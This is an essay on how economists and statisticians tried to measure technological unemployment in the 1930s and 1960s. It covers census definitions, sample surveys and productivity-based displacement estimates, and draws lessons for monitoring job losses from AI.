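# Measuring technological unemployment in the 1930s and 1960s, and the lessons for monitoring job loss from AI

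## What technological unemployment is and why it is hard to count

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by changes in methods of production that reduce the labour needed. The change can be a new machine, a new chemical process or a better layout of the shop floor. Economists have disagreed since the early nineteenth century about whether such unemployment can last. American economists and officials twice took up the narrower question of how many people it had put out of work, first from the late 1920s until the Second World War and again from the mid-1950s to 1966. Both times they gathered much useful data but failed to agree on a number, and artificial intelligence has now raised the question again.

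The United States had no unemployment statistics when the first debate began. As a contributor to The New Republic (1927) pointed out, it had no general system of labour exchanges where the jobless could register and so be counted. Employment in factories and on the railways had fallen after 1921, but economists could not tell how many of those workers had found jobs in trades that no agency surveyed. In 1930 President Herbert Hoover appointed a committee of officials, employers, trade unionists and economists to advise on better statistics, and later asked it to consider technological unemployment too. Its findings appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931), but by then the Depression had overshadowed the original question. Business revived between 1933 and 1937, but Fledderus and van Kleeck (1944) recalled in *Technology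 and Livelihood* that employment lagged behind production and that people heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more often. At the end of 1936 the Works Progress Administration, a federal relief agency, set up a research project on the subject. War orders and conscription then absorbed the unemployed, and economists largely dropped the subject.

The second debate was about "automation", a word the historian Jason Resnikoff traces to a 1946 remark by D. S. Harder, a vice president of Ford, as a reviewer reports in Catalyst's *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022). By the mid-1950s manufacturers were linking machine tools into continuous lines, and large offices were installing computers. Unemployment rose to nearly 7 per cent in 1958, and after the next recession, in 1960–61, it stayed above 5 per cent for several years. Some economists held that automation had changed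 the kind of worker employers wanted, so growth alone would not re-employ the jobless. Others, including President Kennedy's economic advisers, blamed weak demand. In 1964 Congress cut taxes and created a commission on automation. Military spending on Vietnam rose soon afterwards, unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 1966, and the debate faded before anyone had established how much automation had contributed to unemployment.

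### A lost job, a jobless person, a smaller total

Economists classify unemployment by cause. Cyclical unemployment comes from a general fall in demand, as in a recession, and shrinks when demand recovers. Structural unemployment persists because the jobless lack the skills that open jobs require or live too far from those jobs. Technological unemployment can overlap with both. For example, a miner who loses a job to a machine, and finds no other for years because mining is the valley's only industry, is both technologically and structurally unemployed.

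Displacement is a narrower event, the loss of a particular job because a technology does its work. A displaced worker does not necessarily become unemployed. Jerome (1934) estimated in *The Effects of Mechanization* that sound film cut the employment of cinema musicians by about half. A violinist who moved straight from a cinema to a hotel band had lost a job to a machine without ever being unemployed. Writers of the 1930s called this re-employment elsewhere in the economy "absorption". Total employment is a separate matter, because the people who gain work from an invention are seldom those who lose it. *Automation Anxiety*, in The Wilson Quarterly, cites Leopold Bloom's thought in James Joyce's *Ulysses* that an invention would take one fellow's job and give another fellow a job making it.

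These quantities can differ greatly. *Introduction to "Mechanization in Industry"* (Mills, 1934) gives an example from American farming between 1919 and 1927. Technical improvements in those years were large enough to displace 2,530,000 farm workers if output had stayed the same. Farmers mostly used the improvements to grow more, and only about 800,000 workers actually left. Jerome called hypothetical losses like the first figure "constructive" displacement, which includes jobs that would have existed under the old methods but were never created. Either figure could be reported as the number of jobs lost to the tractor, but neither is a count of the unemployed, since some of those who left farming found work in town.

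Technological unemployment is also hard to count because it depends on how long displaced workers stay out of work. In 1930 the economist Paul Douglas insisted that, strictly speaking, technological unemployment does not exist, because industry absorbs displaced workers elsewhere in the long run. Ewan Clague, a Yale economist who wrote a memorandum for Hoover's committee, asked in reply how long the long run was. If machines displace 200,000 workers every year and each takes six months to find a new job, about 100,000 are out of work because of machines on any given day, even though all of them are eventually absorbed. Nobody then knew how long displaced workers actually took to find new jobs, and Clague wanted someone to find out.

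Economists have done little since to settle the terms. For *What is Technological Unemployment*, an Oxford working paper, Küsters and Schneider (2025) searched twelve leading economics journals for the phrase and read the 133 articles that used it substantively. Eighty-five gave no definition. The other 48 mostly offered a few words, and few articles made clear how many people or how long a period they meant. Some economists apply the term to an individual or an occupation, while others use it only for a rise in the national unemployment rate. Evidence that typesetters lost their work to computers while the national rate stayed the same would prove to the first group that technological unemployment exists, but cast doubt on it for the second. Of the 133 articles, 97 accepted that technological unemployment was possible and only four denied it, but Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of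 this agreement rests on people meaning different things. They propose reserving the term for people who lose work because of a new technique and do not find another job straight away, and stating a scale and a duration with every use.

Susskind (2026), an economist lecturing at Gresham College, observes that people who are out of work care little whether they could in principle do the existing jobs. The answer matters a good deal, though, to a government choosing between retraining, public spending and doing nothing.

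### Kaplan's coal mine

A better definition would not have made technological unemployment easy to count. Six months after the Works Progress Administration's National Research Project began, its associate director, Irving Kaplan, wrote a paper for a meeting of Washington statisticians, published in 1937 as *The Research Program of the National Research Project*. He took the simplest case he could think of, in which a coal mine installs a machine that loads coal, keeps some of its hand-loaders to work with the machine, and lays off the others. Anyone can observe the machine and the layoffs, but it is still hard to tell whether the machine displaced these men.

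If the mine had to mechanize or close, the loading machine eliminated some men's jobs and saved the rest. The pressure to mechanize may have come from a rival mine with better conditions for hand-loading but worse conditions for machines. Once mechanized, the first mine may take business from the rival, whose men then lose work even though their own mine has no loading machines. The pressure may instead have come from another fuel, in which case the original cause of the job losses was outside the coal industry.

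Counting becomes harder when the order of events changes. A mine might close first and reopen later with loading machines. The economics are the same as in "mechanize or close", but the new workforce differs from the old one, and so much time has passed since the layoffs that nobody can identify the workers the machines replaced. Or a mine might install the machines and raise production, so that no one leaves, then cut back or close some time later. Kaplan asked whether, in this second case, the machines had reduced employment at all and, if so, which of the departing men they had displaced.

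He then imagined a case with no such difficulties, in which everybody agrees that a known machine displaced nine men. Two stay on at the same plant, but one of them takes the place of another worker, whom the plant lays off. One man gets a job with a new firm, one gets a job with an old firm, one opens a grocery store, and one peddles shoelaces. One falls ill, one goes on vacation, and one is looking for a job. Kaplan thought only the man looking for a job could plainly still be called technologically unemployed.

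Nine jobs have gone, and eight people have left the payroll, seven of them from those nine jobs and one pushed out by the transfer. A survey might count between one and five of the eight as unemployed, depending on whether the person pushed out has found work, whether peddling shoelaces counts as a job, and whether the sick man and the holidaymaker intend to look for work. The man who moved to the old firm may also have taken a job that another applicant would have got, and a follow-up of the nine would miss that applicant.

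Kaplan concluded that few job-seekers "can be labelled for the source of their unemployment". Insisting on separating out technological unemployment would "artificially limit its scope and magnitude, perhaps to the point of extinction", since hardly anyone could be identified as technologically unemployed. He wanted to study the whole economy instead. He argued that technical change reduces employment for long only when it saves more labour than growing production requires. Unemployment rises when production also grows too slowly to employ people entering the labour force.

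His argument is stronger against methods that classify individual workers as technologically unemployed or not than against estimates of the total. A researcher might estimate the jobs lost to loaders by comparing mining districts that had bought them with similar districts that had not, without identifying the displaced miners. But if the unmechanized districts lost business to mechanized rivals, the loaders would have affected employment in both groups, and the comparison would have to account for that.

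### Why the cause and the layoff drift apart

Clague had reached a similar difficulty six years earlier by a different route. His memorandum in the Bureau of Labor Statistics report sorts the causes of unemployment into five groups:

- seasonal changes in particular industries
- cyclical swings affecting all of industry
- long-run trends, meaning technical improvements on the one hand and, on the other, falling demand for an industry's products or the movement of manufacturing to other regions
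- friction in the labour market, including the lack of any means of moving workers quickly to new trades
- personal factors such as illness

For convenience, Clague then used "technological unemployment" for the whole third group. The term therefore included workers in a dying trade that machines had not affected, whom the usual definition leaves out.

The groups are hard to tell apart. Clague's first example was a car plant that had laid off men in December 1930. The cause could have been the ordinary year-end lull or the Depression, and he thought perhaps even the employers could not have said which.

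His most important example concerns the business cycle. A firm that installs labour-saving machinery in a boom needs fewer workers for each unit of output, but it keeps everyone because its orders are growing. When the boom ends, it has more workers than it needs and lays off the surplus. These layoffs look wholly cyclical because they come in a slump, though the firm might have kept some of those workers if it had never bought the machines. If a company adopted AI tools while sales were rising and cut staff in the next recession, those layoffs would look cyclical in the same way.

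New machines can also eliminate jobs at firms that did not adopt them. A firm with new machines and record output per worker may be expanding and hiring while a competitor that has not bought a machine for years closes. The competitor's closure will look like a financial failure. Hoover's committee took this point from Clague and put it more strongly, saying that the displacement might occur in the plant that made the improvement, in a competing plant several thousand miles away, or in a plant that made totally different products.

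Personal factors also make technological unemployment hard to count. A factory trying to become more efficient would probably dismiss its least adaptable workers first. These workers would then have trouble finding other jobs and would in time come to blame their own shortcomings. Clague thought that clear cases in which a technical change visibly led to a layoff would be hard to find, and that a researcher who studied only those cases could not easily tell whether they were typical.

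### Three faults, and what failure means

Three problems recur in attempts to measure technological unemployment, old and new. Indicator validity is whether a statistic measures what people take it to measure. The figure of 2,530,000 farm workers is a sound estimate of labour saved at constant output but a bad estimate of how many people lost their jobs. Attribution means establishing that a given technology caused a given job loss, which statisticians cannot do in the case of Kaplan's coal mine. Detection lag is the time between a job loss, or the technical change behind it, and its appearance in usable data. Part of the lag is administrative. In February 1931, ten months after the April 1930 census, Hoover's committee still had only partial figures for workers on layoff without pay. The rest is economic, as when Clague's firm buys the machines in one year and dismisses the workers in another,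 and faster tabulation cannot remove it.

A statistic can have one fault without the others. For example, a monthly count of the unemployed may be accurate and prompt but not show why people lost their jobs, while a careful study of one factory may establish the cause of its layoffs but be published after the workers have scattered.

The earlier attempts never produced a count of the technologically unemployed that other economists accepted, although the data were often good. By late 1930 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was collecting monthly reports from plants that employed about 40 per cent of all factory wage earners, and the relief agency's project later surveyed more than 700 plants. Meredith Givens, a technical adviser to Hoover's committee, guessed that mechanization might account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of joblessness, according to passages from the historian Amy Sue Bix that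 a blogger reproduced on Econlib. Jerome, who had spent years collecting evidence on machines, listed six questions about their effect on labour, including whether they permanently increase unemployment. He wrote that for some of the six, no source offered enough evidence for a convincing answer.

Several of the researchers had expected this. Before his project had written most of its reports, Kaplan declared that isolating the technologically unemployed was not feasible. Clague wanted studies of displaced workers and had made one himself, but he told the committee that it would be foolhardy to begin a study of long-run causes in the winter of 1930–31. The season and the slump accounted for so much unemployment that he thought it nearly impossible to separate out the rest.

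## Counting the unemployed

Kaplan's plan to study the whole economy instead of labelling individual job-seekers required a count of everyone out of work. A regular national count began only in December 1939, when the debate about machines and unemployment was nearly over.

Census-takers had asked about unemployment since 1880. David Card's *Origins of the Unemployment Rate* traces the question through the censuses of 1890, 1900 and 1910, and reports that the Census Bureau dropped it in 1920, just as a severe recession began. Estimates of the number out of work at the worst of that recession ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 million. Economists who later asked whether machines had raised unemployment during the 1920s therefore had no reliable starting figure. Early in 1930, only ten states were gathering local figures, according to Time's *Jobless*. Hoover had just announced that employment was rising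 again, while Frances Perkins, New York's industrial commissioner, said her state's January unemployment was the worst in 15 years.

### The 1930 census

The census of April 1930 was supposed to replace guesses about unemployment with a count. Enumerators asked every gainful worker, meaning anyone who usually had an occupation, whether they had been at work the day before. They asked those who had not been at work further questions, and the Census Bureau sorted these people into classes. Class A held people who had no job, were able to work and were looking for work. Class B held people who had a job but were on layoff without pay. In August the bureau announced a total of 2,508,151, about 5 per cent of workers. *Without Work* (1930), in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, noted that this figure left out the people on layoff.

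By then the count was in dispute. In its history of the 1930 census, the Census Bureau admits that it had not planned to process the unemployment answers until much later, and that critics attacked the numbers it rushed out as too low. Charles Persons, the economist hired to direct the unemployment count, resigned in May after a long disagreement with officials. A press article of the time, which appears in Collier's *Harvard economics Ph.D. alumnus, later NLRB judge, Charles E. Persons, 1913*, suggested that the administration wanted figures that would bolster business confidence. Another newspaper report, *Faked Figures*, repeated Persons's charge that officials had juggled the numbers, and put the true number of unemployed in June at about 5 million.

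The census returns do not support a figure as high as 5 million, but Persons had a point about the definitions. Class B amounted to 1.6 per cent of gainful workers, so adding it would have raised the published total by about a third. Hoover's own committee agreed that either class alone gave "an inadequate and misleading picture". Leaving out Class B could also hide technological unemployment. Clague's firm, which buys machines in a boom and sheds workers in the slump, might well have told its men to wait for a recall. The published total would have excluded them until they began to look for other work.

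Between censuses, officials could only project the number of unemployed. In October 1930 Hoover gave reporters a private estimate of the current total. Press accounts have him saying 3.5 million, but in the transcript, published in Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1930), someone struck out that figure and wrote in 4.5 million. The editors of his papers found two calculations behind the two figures, both starting from Class A. One applied the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate that employment in all industries had fallen by 5.6 per cent, and gave a little over 3.5 million. The other applied the 10.5 per cent fall in an index based on reports from about 13,000 manufacturers, and gave a little over 4.5 million. Choosing between them meant judging whether factories were a fair guide to building sites, offices and repair shops, for which the government had few or no figures.

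Congress ordered a second count for January 1931. Enumerators returned to 21 cities with the same schedule and found that Class A had risen from 8.2 to 20.4 per cent of gainful workers, and Class B from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent. The recount made it clear that unemployment was serious, and it showed that a census could be badly out of date within nine months. It did not test Persons's complaint, because it used the same definitions as the original.

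### A sample in place of a canvass

Hoover thought frequent counting impractical. When he appointed his committee, he said that accurate quarterly figures would require a house-to-house canvass of the whole country, at a cost of ten or fifteen million dollars a year. In its report, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published, the committee held that the only perfectly satisfactory method was to register all the unemployed, as countries with universal unemployment insurance did. The United States had no such insurance. Under Roosevelt, Time still reported that the president knew no more about the extent of joblessness than Hoover had, while the American Federation of Labor estimated that 10.3 million people were unemployed.

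Sampling solved the cost problem. In August 1937 Congress authorised a voluntary registration, and postmen delivered a form to each household for the unemployed to fill in. Statisticians at the Census Bureau expected the returns to be hard to interpret, and got money to check them. Postmen on a random sample of routes interviewed families about their work during one week in November. As Card recounts, this was the bureau's first scientifically designed national sample, and in January 1938 it produced an unemployment rate of 20.2 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

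That rate counted people on federal relief projects as unemployed. Without them it was 16.4 per cent. In *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, the economist Michael Darby later called it a major conceptual error to count relief workers as unemployed, as the standard estimates for 1933 to 1943 did. Which figure is better depends on the question. A displaced miner who was building roads for the Works Progress Administration had a wage, and a study of hardship might reasonably count him as employed. But he was on the project because private industry had not hired him, so a study of technological unemployment would have to count him as unemployed.

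After the check, statisticians at the Works Progress Administration planned a monthly sample survey, which began in 64 counties in December 1939. The Census Bureau took it over in 1942, and it became the Current Population Survey, still the source of the official unemployment rate. The annual rates that books now give for the 1930s rest on weaker evidence. Bowman and Martin (1961) explain in *Special Report on Unemployment Statistics* that officials reconstructed these rates afterwards from other sources, and they warn readers to treat them only as general magnitudes.

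### From gainful workers to the labour force

The new surveys also changed who could be counted as unemployed. Until 1930, census-takers had looked for the unemployed only among people who usually had an occupation. From 1937, interviewers asked what a person had done in a particular week. They classed people who had worked as employed, and people who had not worked but were looking for work as unemployed. These two groups made up the labour force, and everyone else was outside it.

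The change brought in people the older rule had missed. In theory, a girl who left school in 1930 and could not find a first job was not unemployed, because she had no usual occupation and so was not a gainful worker. Clarence Long (1958), in *The Concept of Unemployment and Labor Force*, doubts that enumerators always followed this rule. After 1940, a girl in the same position counted as unemployed. This matters for any study of machines because a firm can cut its workforce by no longer hiring. Jerome called the loss of jobs in this way "constructive" displacement, and the people who bear the loss have never held those jobs.

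The change also left some people uncounted. A fifty-year-old hand-loader in a mining valley who had given up looking for work was still a gainful worker in 1930, though not in Class A. In the first version of the monthly survey, interviewers asked people why they were not looking, and counted those who believed no work was available as unemployed. The Census Bureau dropped that question in July 1945 because it did not trust the answers. From then on, such a man counted as unemployed only if he volunteered the reason himself, an exception that Bowman and Martin describe as designed for small communities where a large plant had closed. Otherwise he was counted as outside the labour force, and the unemployment rate fell. If 6 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 2 of them stop looking, the rate falls from 6 per cent to about 4 per cent, though nobody has found a job.

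The main rate from the 1937 check also left out part-time workers who wanted more work, a further 10.2 per cent of the labour force. The monthly survey did not count such workers as unemployed either. Bowman and Martin explain that under its rules, a person who worked for one hour on Monday, was then laid off and spent the rest of the week looking for a job counted as employed.

Officials closed one gap in January 1957, when they began counting workers on temporary layoff with a promise of recall within 30 days as unemployed. These workers had previously counted as employed, much as the 1930 headline total had excluded Class B. A review had found that employers were increasingly using temporary layoffs as a prelude to permanent ones, and that many of the promised recalls never came.

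### Long's objection

Clarence Long, an economist who later sat in Congress, thought the monthly unemployment figure had no theory behind it. In *The Concept of Unemployment* (1942), he called it a magnitude "of illegitimate conception", a product of statistical convenience. He argued that unemployment was several different quantities, and that a single number that had to serve every purpose could not safely serve any important one.

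Long explained in his 1958 restatement that willingness to work depends on the wage, but interviewers never asked what wage a job-seeker would accept. A displaced craftsman who would accept only his old rate therefore counted the same as a labourer who would accept any wage. He also thought that the figure included people who pretended to look for work to collect unemployment insurance, but left out the idle hours of part-time workers. In the worst month he could estimate, those hours equalled 1.2 million full-time jobs.

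Officials replied that a cruder measure was better than a subtler one that interviewers could not repeat. Bowman and Martin argued that people can report whether they looked for work, whereas wanting work is a state of mind. Between 1946 and 1950 the Census Bureau ran eight special surveys to find jobless people who wanted work but had not searched for it. It decided that probing more deeply would include many people with little real attachment to the labour market. William Berridge, who had made unemployment estimates before the survey existed, told a later generation of critics in his *Additional Comments* that they forgot how lucky they were to have a direct measure at all.

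Long's calculations tend to support the reply. He rebuilt the labour force for 1947 to 1956 by his own rules and got figures 2 to 7 per cent smaller than the official ones. But the ratio between the two was much the same in recessions as in years of high employment. So the definitions affected the level of the figures far more than their movement over time, and a measure whose error is steady can still show change. This defence would fail if a technology drove people out of the labour force or into a few hours of casual work, because the groups that the survey left out would grow and the error would change.

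### The Gordon Committee

In 1961 critics accused the government of overstating unemployment, after others had accused it in 1930 of hiding it. The rate was still close to 7 per cent months after the recession had ended, and that September *Reader's Digest* attacked the figures as alarmist. Bowman and Martin, who worked on statistical standards at the Bureau of the Budget, published a defence of the figures a month later. To the complaint that teenagers, married women and other supposedly marginal workers inflated the total, they replied that the labour force had remained a stable share of the population. They also calculated that with the 1957 mix of ages and sexes, the 1960 rate would have been less than 0.2 percentage points lower. Separate records from unemployment insurance supported the survey, as both the insured rate and the survey rate were about a third higher in 1959 than in 1956.

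President Kennedy asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by the Berkeley economist Robert Gordon, to settle the matter. The committee reported in 1962 and found no sign that anyone had manipulated the statistics. It recommended keeping job search as the test of unemployment, but wanted interviewers to apply the test more precisely and people who had given up searching to be counted separately.

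The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted most of this in January 1967, after trials on a separate sample. To count as unemployed, a person now had to have taken a specific step to find work in the previous four weeks, such as visiting an employment office, and had to be available to start. The bureau also raised the minimum age from 14 to 16. People who had not looked for work because they thought there was none no longer counted as unemployed, even if they volunteered that reason, so the exception for towns that had lost a large plant disappeared. The new rules gave a cleaner measure, but they arrived after the automation debate had faded, and they removed from the unemployment rate some of the people who had caused the most concern in that debate.

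### Looking for AI in the Current Population Survey

Today's survey still broadly follows those rules. It covers roughly 60,000 households a month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. If AI systems take over much of the writing of advertising copy, a copywriter who loses her job and looks for another will correctly count as unemployed, with copywriting as her last occupation. However, the survey does not establish that AI was the cause.

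The official unemployment rate misses many workers who lose their jobs. A worker who retires early, or returns to university without looking for work, leaves the labour force. One who delivers meals for a few hours a week while searching for a better job counts as employed. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, lists the omission of people who have stopped looking and of the underemployed as limits of the official rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes broader rates that include both groups, but even these exclude people who want a job and have not looked for one in a year.

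New graduates are hard to track because a firm that adopts AI may dismiss nobody and simply stop recruiting. The survey counts a graduate who is looking for work as unemployed, which is an improvement on 1930, but it classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate looking for work as a copywriter is therefore recorded as a new entrant with no occupation if she has never worked, or as an unemployed waitress if she waited on tables at college. Neither case raises recorded unemployment among copywriters. An analyst could still notice a rise in joblessness among young people with degrees, but it would look the same if employers had stopped hiring because interest rates were high.

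Classification by last job also makes unemployment rates for single occupations misleading. Suppose 96,000 copywriters have jobs and 4,000 are looking for work, a rate of 4 per cent. AI then eliminates half of the jobs. Two years later 48,000 copywriters are employed, and all but 2,000 of the others have moved into different work, retired or stopped searching. The unemployment rate for copywriters is 4 per cent again, although half the jobs are gone. The number of employed copywriters is a better signal, but Beech notes that the monthly figures are hard to narrow to a single occupation such as computer programming, and small samples make the numbers fluctuate.

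The survey is also losing respondents. About nine in ten of the households it approached took part in the early 2010s, and by 2025 fewer than seven in ten did. A government shutdown stopped collection for October 2025, so that month has no unemployment rate. In August 2026 Beech warned that the long decline in response may make the survey less representative. The Census Bureau adjusts for differences in age, sex and race between respondents and the population. It cannot adjust in the same way for a difference it does not observe, such as a greater reluctance to respond among people who have just lost a job, and nobody knows which way such an error would push the rate. AI may at first change the unemployment rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and a gradual shift in who answers could hide or imitate a change that small.

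Political disputes about the figures have also returned. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a run of disappointing jobs reports. HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact on the jobs* (2025) reported the following month that 40 economists had asked the government to collect more data on AI and employment.

The registration that Hoover's committee wanted now exists in part, because the government publishes data on unemployment insurance claims every week. Claims data come out faster than the survey, but they are incomplete. Independent contractors and people without recent employment are generally ineligible, so graduates looking for a first job are missing here too. Beech also cites an estimate by the Bureau of Labor Statistics that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

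The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions on AI adoption to the Current Population Survey. Because the same households take part for several months in a row, analysts could see whether people who reported using AI at work were more or less likely than others to be out of work soon afterwards. The questions would be less useful for studying people employers never hired, since only people with jobs can report on AI use at work.

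## Deriving job losses from output per worker

Household surveys can identify the unemployed, but they seldom show why people lost their jobs. Economists in both debates therefore often measured the rise in output per worker and calculated how many workers industry no longer needed. Most of the large estimates of job losses in both periods came from this method.

Suppose a shoe factory employs 100 people and new machines raise output per worker by 25 per cent. To make the same number of shoes, the factory now needs only 80 people, and economists would say that the machines displaced the other 20. In general, if an industry employs E people and output per worker rises by a fraction g, displacement is E × (1 − 1/(1 + g)). Doubling output per worker therefore displaces half the workers.

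The loss of 20 jobs assumes that the factory makes the same number of shoes as before. If it sells 10 per cent more, it needs 88 people. Economists of the 1930s would then have said that the machines displaced 20 workers, that higher production absorbed eight, and that the net loss was 12. The payroll would fall by only 12. The 20 and the eight are calculated figures, so they don't mean that anyone left the factory and came back.

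### The 1920s in three numbers

David Weintraub, an economist who later directed the relief agency's research project, applied this reasoning to the 1920s in an article of December 1932. Corey, in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, a Marxist account of the Depression, reprints his results. For each year, Weintraub split the change in the number of factory wage earners into a part due to efficiency and a part due to the volume of production. His figures for manufacturing, in thousands of workers, are these:

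| Year | Due to efficiency | Due to production | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | −163 | −2,045 | −2,208 |
| 1922 | −935 | +1,759 | +824 |
| 1923 | −183 | +1,350 | +1,167 |
| 1924 | −276 | −584 | −860 |
| 1925 | −495 | +948 | +453 |
| 1926 | −93 | +211 | +118 |
| 1927 | −68 | −204 | −272 |
| 1928 | −503 | +440 | −63 |
| 1929 | −116 | +541 | +425 |
| Total | −2,832 | +2,416 | −416 |

By this reckoning, rising efficiency displaced 2,832,000 factory workers in nine years, and growing production reabsorbed 2,416,000. Applying the formula just once, to the 9 million wage earners employed in manufacturing in 1919, gives a similar displacement. *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934) cites the economist Frederick Mills's estimate that output per factory wage earner rose by 43 per cent between 1919 and 1929, which gives 2.7 million. Weintraub's estimate that output per man-hour rose by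 48 per cent between 1920 and 1929 gives 2.9 million.

The estimate of job losses depends on which year's output the economist holds fixed. Factory output rose by about 42 per cent from 1919 to 1929. With 1919 methods, manufacturers would have needed about 12.8 million wage earners to produce the 1929 output, 3.8 million more than they needed with the new methods. The same data therefore support a displacement of 2.7 million jobs based on 1919 output or 3.8 million based on 1929 output, though the larger figure includes jobs that nobody ever held.

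Weintraub's table also makes it look as if machines displaced workers mostly during recoveries. The three largest displacements fell in 1922, 1925 and 1928, each after a year in which falling production had cost jobs. In 1922 the method shows 935,000 workers displaced, yet factories added 824,000 people that year. Output per worker often jumps when business recovers, because firms that cut staff in a slump can meet the first new orders without hiring everyone back.

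To get a figure for the whole economy, Corey added the railways and coal mines to manufacturing and found that employment in the three had fallen by 1,003,000 since 1920. He wrote that higher productivity had permanently displaced all of these workers. But in Weintraub's breakdown, the railways lost 71,000 jobs because they carried less, and the mines lost 76,000 because they dug less. Corey replied that technology was still to blame, because lorries and electricity had taken the trade away. He may have been right, but he was now relying on a judgement about markets rather than on the productivity figures.

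To estimate unemployment from the number of displaced workers, Corey also had to know what had happened in the rest of the economy. He quoted the economist Wesley Mitchell, who estimated early in 1929 that unemployment had risen by more than 650,000 between 1920 and 1927. Mitchell called this a minimum and conceded that the figures for groups covering nearly half of all employees were the least reliable. Corey thought the true increase was at least a million. He added a million to a guess of 1.5 million unemployed in 1920 to get 2.5 million.

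The American Federation of Labor, the main trade union body, used a simpler number, the net fall in employment. In a statement printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, it said that factories had produced 42 per cent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 with 585,000 fewer workers, and that rising production "actually took away 585,000 jobs". As a net figure, this was much smaller than Weintraub's 2.8 million, but it was still too large. Mills (1938), in *Employment Opportunities in Manufacturing Industries of the United States*, found from census returns that the number of wage earners fell by 161,000 while the number of salaried employees rose by 20,000.

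The federation probably relied on employment figures that were too low. Statisticians told Hoover's committee that the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of factory employment, which was based on a sample of plants, tended to fall too far over long periods. Output per worker is output divided by employment, so an employment total that is too low also makes productivity look too high. The federation thought output per wage earner had risen by 53 per cent, but dividing its own output figure by the census change in employment gives about 45 per cent. Mills's later series, from a sample covering nearly half of factory wage earners, shows increases of 41 per cent per wage earner and 46 per cent per man-hour.

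### The National Research Project

Weintraub and Kaplan's project at the Works Progress Administration was a much larger inquiry into how far industrial techniques had changed and how this had affected employment and unemployment. Federal agencies, including the Bureau of Mines and the Tariff Commission, opened their records. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute where Mills worked, also took part. Field staff surveyed machinery, raw materials and labour in manufacturing, mining, farming and the railways. Other staff collected the work histories of more than 20,000 people.

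In the 1937 Works Progress Administration paper, Kaplan argued that the plant surveys had to measure the labour used in the whole process. He considered it useless to compare the speed of an old machine with that of a new one, because a new machine usually comes with a new layout and new management. The surveyors also had to watch where the process began and ended. One car manufacturer made all its engine parts, while another bought its carburettors from a supplier. If the first began buying carburettors too, its output per worker would rise, although making a car would take as much labour as before.

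Kaplan thought unemployment depended on the growth of total production, which the fixed-output formula leaves out. If output per worker rises by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1 per cent, production must grow by about 4 per cent to keep unemployment from rising. Weintraub and Posner (1937) examined this question nationally in *Unemployment and increasing productivity*, written for a government committee that was preparing a report on technological trends.

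The project's farm studies show that it could measure changes in labour per unit of output well. John Hopkins, an agricultural economist, compared 1909–13 with 1932–36 and found that the direct labour needed for a bushel of wheat had fallen by 54 per cent. The fall was 20 per cent for cotton and only 7 per cent for milk, because tractors are of little help in milking. *Labor Savings in American Industry 1899-1939* (Fabricant, 1945), a survey by an economist at the National Bureau, reports these results.

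Combining the crops into one measure was harder. The project's data implied that labour per unit of farm output had fallen by 16 per cent between the two periods, while the National Bureau's estimate was 26 per cent. The two teams had counted farm workers differently and weighted crops differently, the project by the hours each crop took and the National Bureau by its value. Because the formula treats the fall in labour per unit as displacement, it would have counted about a sixth of farm workers as displaced using the project's data and about a quarter using the National Bureau's.

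Late in 1939, *Time* reported that industrial production had passed its 1937 peak while employment was still more than a million below its own 1937 peak, and it attributed most of the gap to better machinery. It acknowledged that the statistics might be at fault, since a few industries counted heavily in the production index. It was also comparing factory and mine output with jobs in the whole economy, so jobs that shops and building firms had lost in the recession and not yet restored would have seemed lost to machinery.

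### When output does not stand still

Cars and tyres were the standard counter-example to the formula. Between 1914 and 1925 their productivity grew fastest among the industries then measured, yet their employment did not fall. By 1941 economists could see that these industries were not exceptional. Fabricant (1941), in *The Relation Between Factory Employment and Output Since 1899*, compared output and employment in 50 manufacturing industries between 1899 and 1937. Labour per unit of output fell by half in manufacturing as a whole, but output quadrupled, so the number of factory jobs doubled from 5 million to 10 million. Applied to the 5 million factory workers of 1899, the formula gives a loss of 2.5 million jobs.

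The car industry cut labour per unit of output by 88 per cent, more than any other industry, and also had the largest increase in employment. Chemical manufacturers cut labour per unit by 70 per cent and expanded employment by 690 per cent. In the lumber industry, labour per unit rose by 19 per cent, so the formula would show no displacement, but employment fell by a fifth because the industry sold a third less timber. Mills found the same pattern among broader groups of industries between 1914 and 1929. Firms making capital equipment raised output per wage earner by 67 per cent and employment by 45 per cent, both more than makers of consumer goods or building materials.

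Fabricant ranked his 50 industries and found that those with the largest cuts in labour per unit tended to have the largest growth in output. The link between these cuts and employment was much weaker and only just distinguishable from chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that productivity growth creates jobs wherever it occurs. He also warned that errors in the employment data would distort both results.

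The age of the industry mattered more. In a young industry, demand grows so quickly that employment rises even though each unit of output takes less labour. In a mature one, output grows too slowly to offset the labour saved, and employment falls. Fabricant found 55 industries in which both output and employment had been declining since 1929 or earlier. In 34 of them, employment had peaked first, and in ten of those it had peaked more than a decade before output. The fixed-output assumption is therefore close to the truth in an industry whose customers already buy about as much as they want, but badly wrong in a growing one.

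Even in a declining trade, the formula can mislead about the cause of job losses. Between 1929 and 1937, cigar makers cut output by 20 per cent and employment by 33 per cent, while output per man-hour rose by 66 per cent. These figures don't establish that machines caused most of the job loss. Fabricant asked whether cigar sales might have fallen further if makers had not mechanized and cut their prices. If so, the machines saved some jobs, as the loading machines might have done in Kaplan's mine. Fabricant concluded that technological unemployment "can scarcely be estimated with existing statistics".

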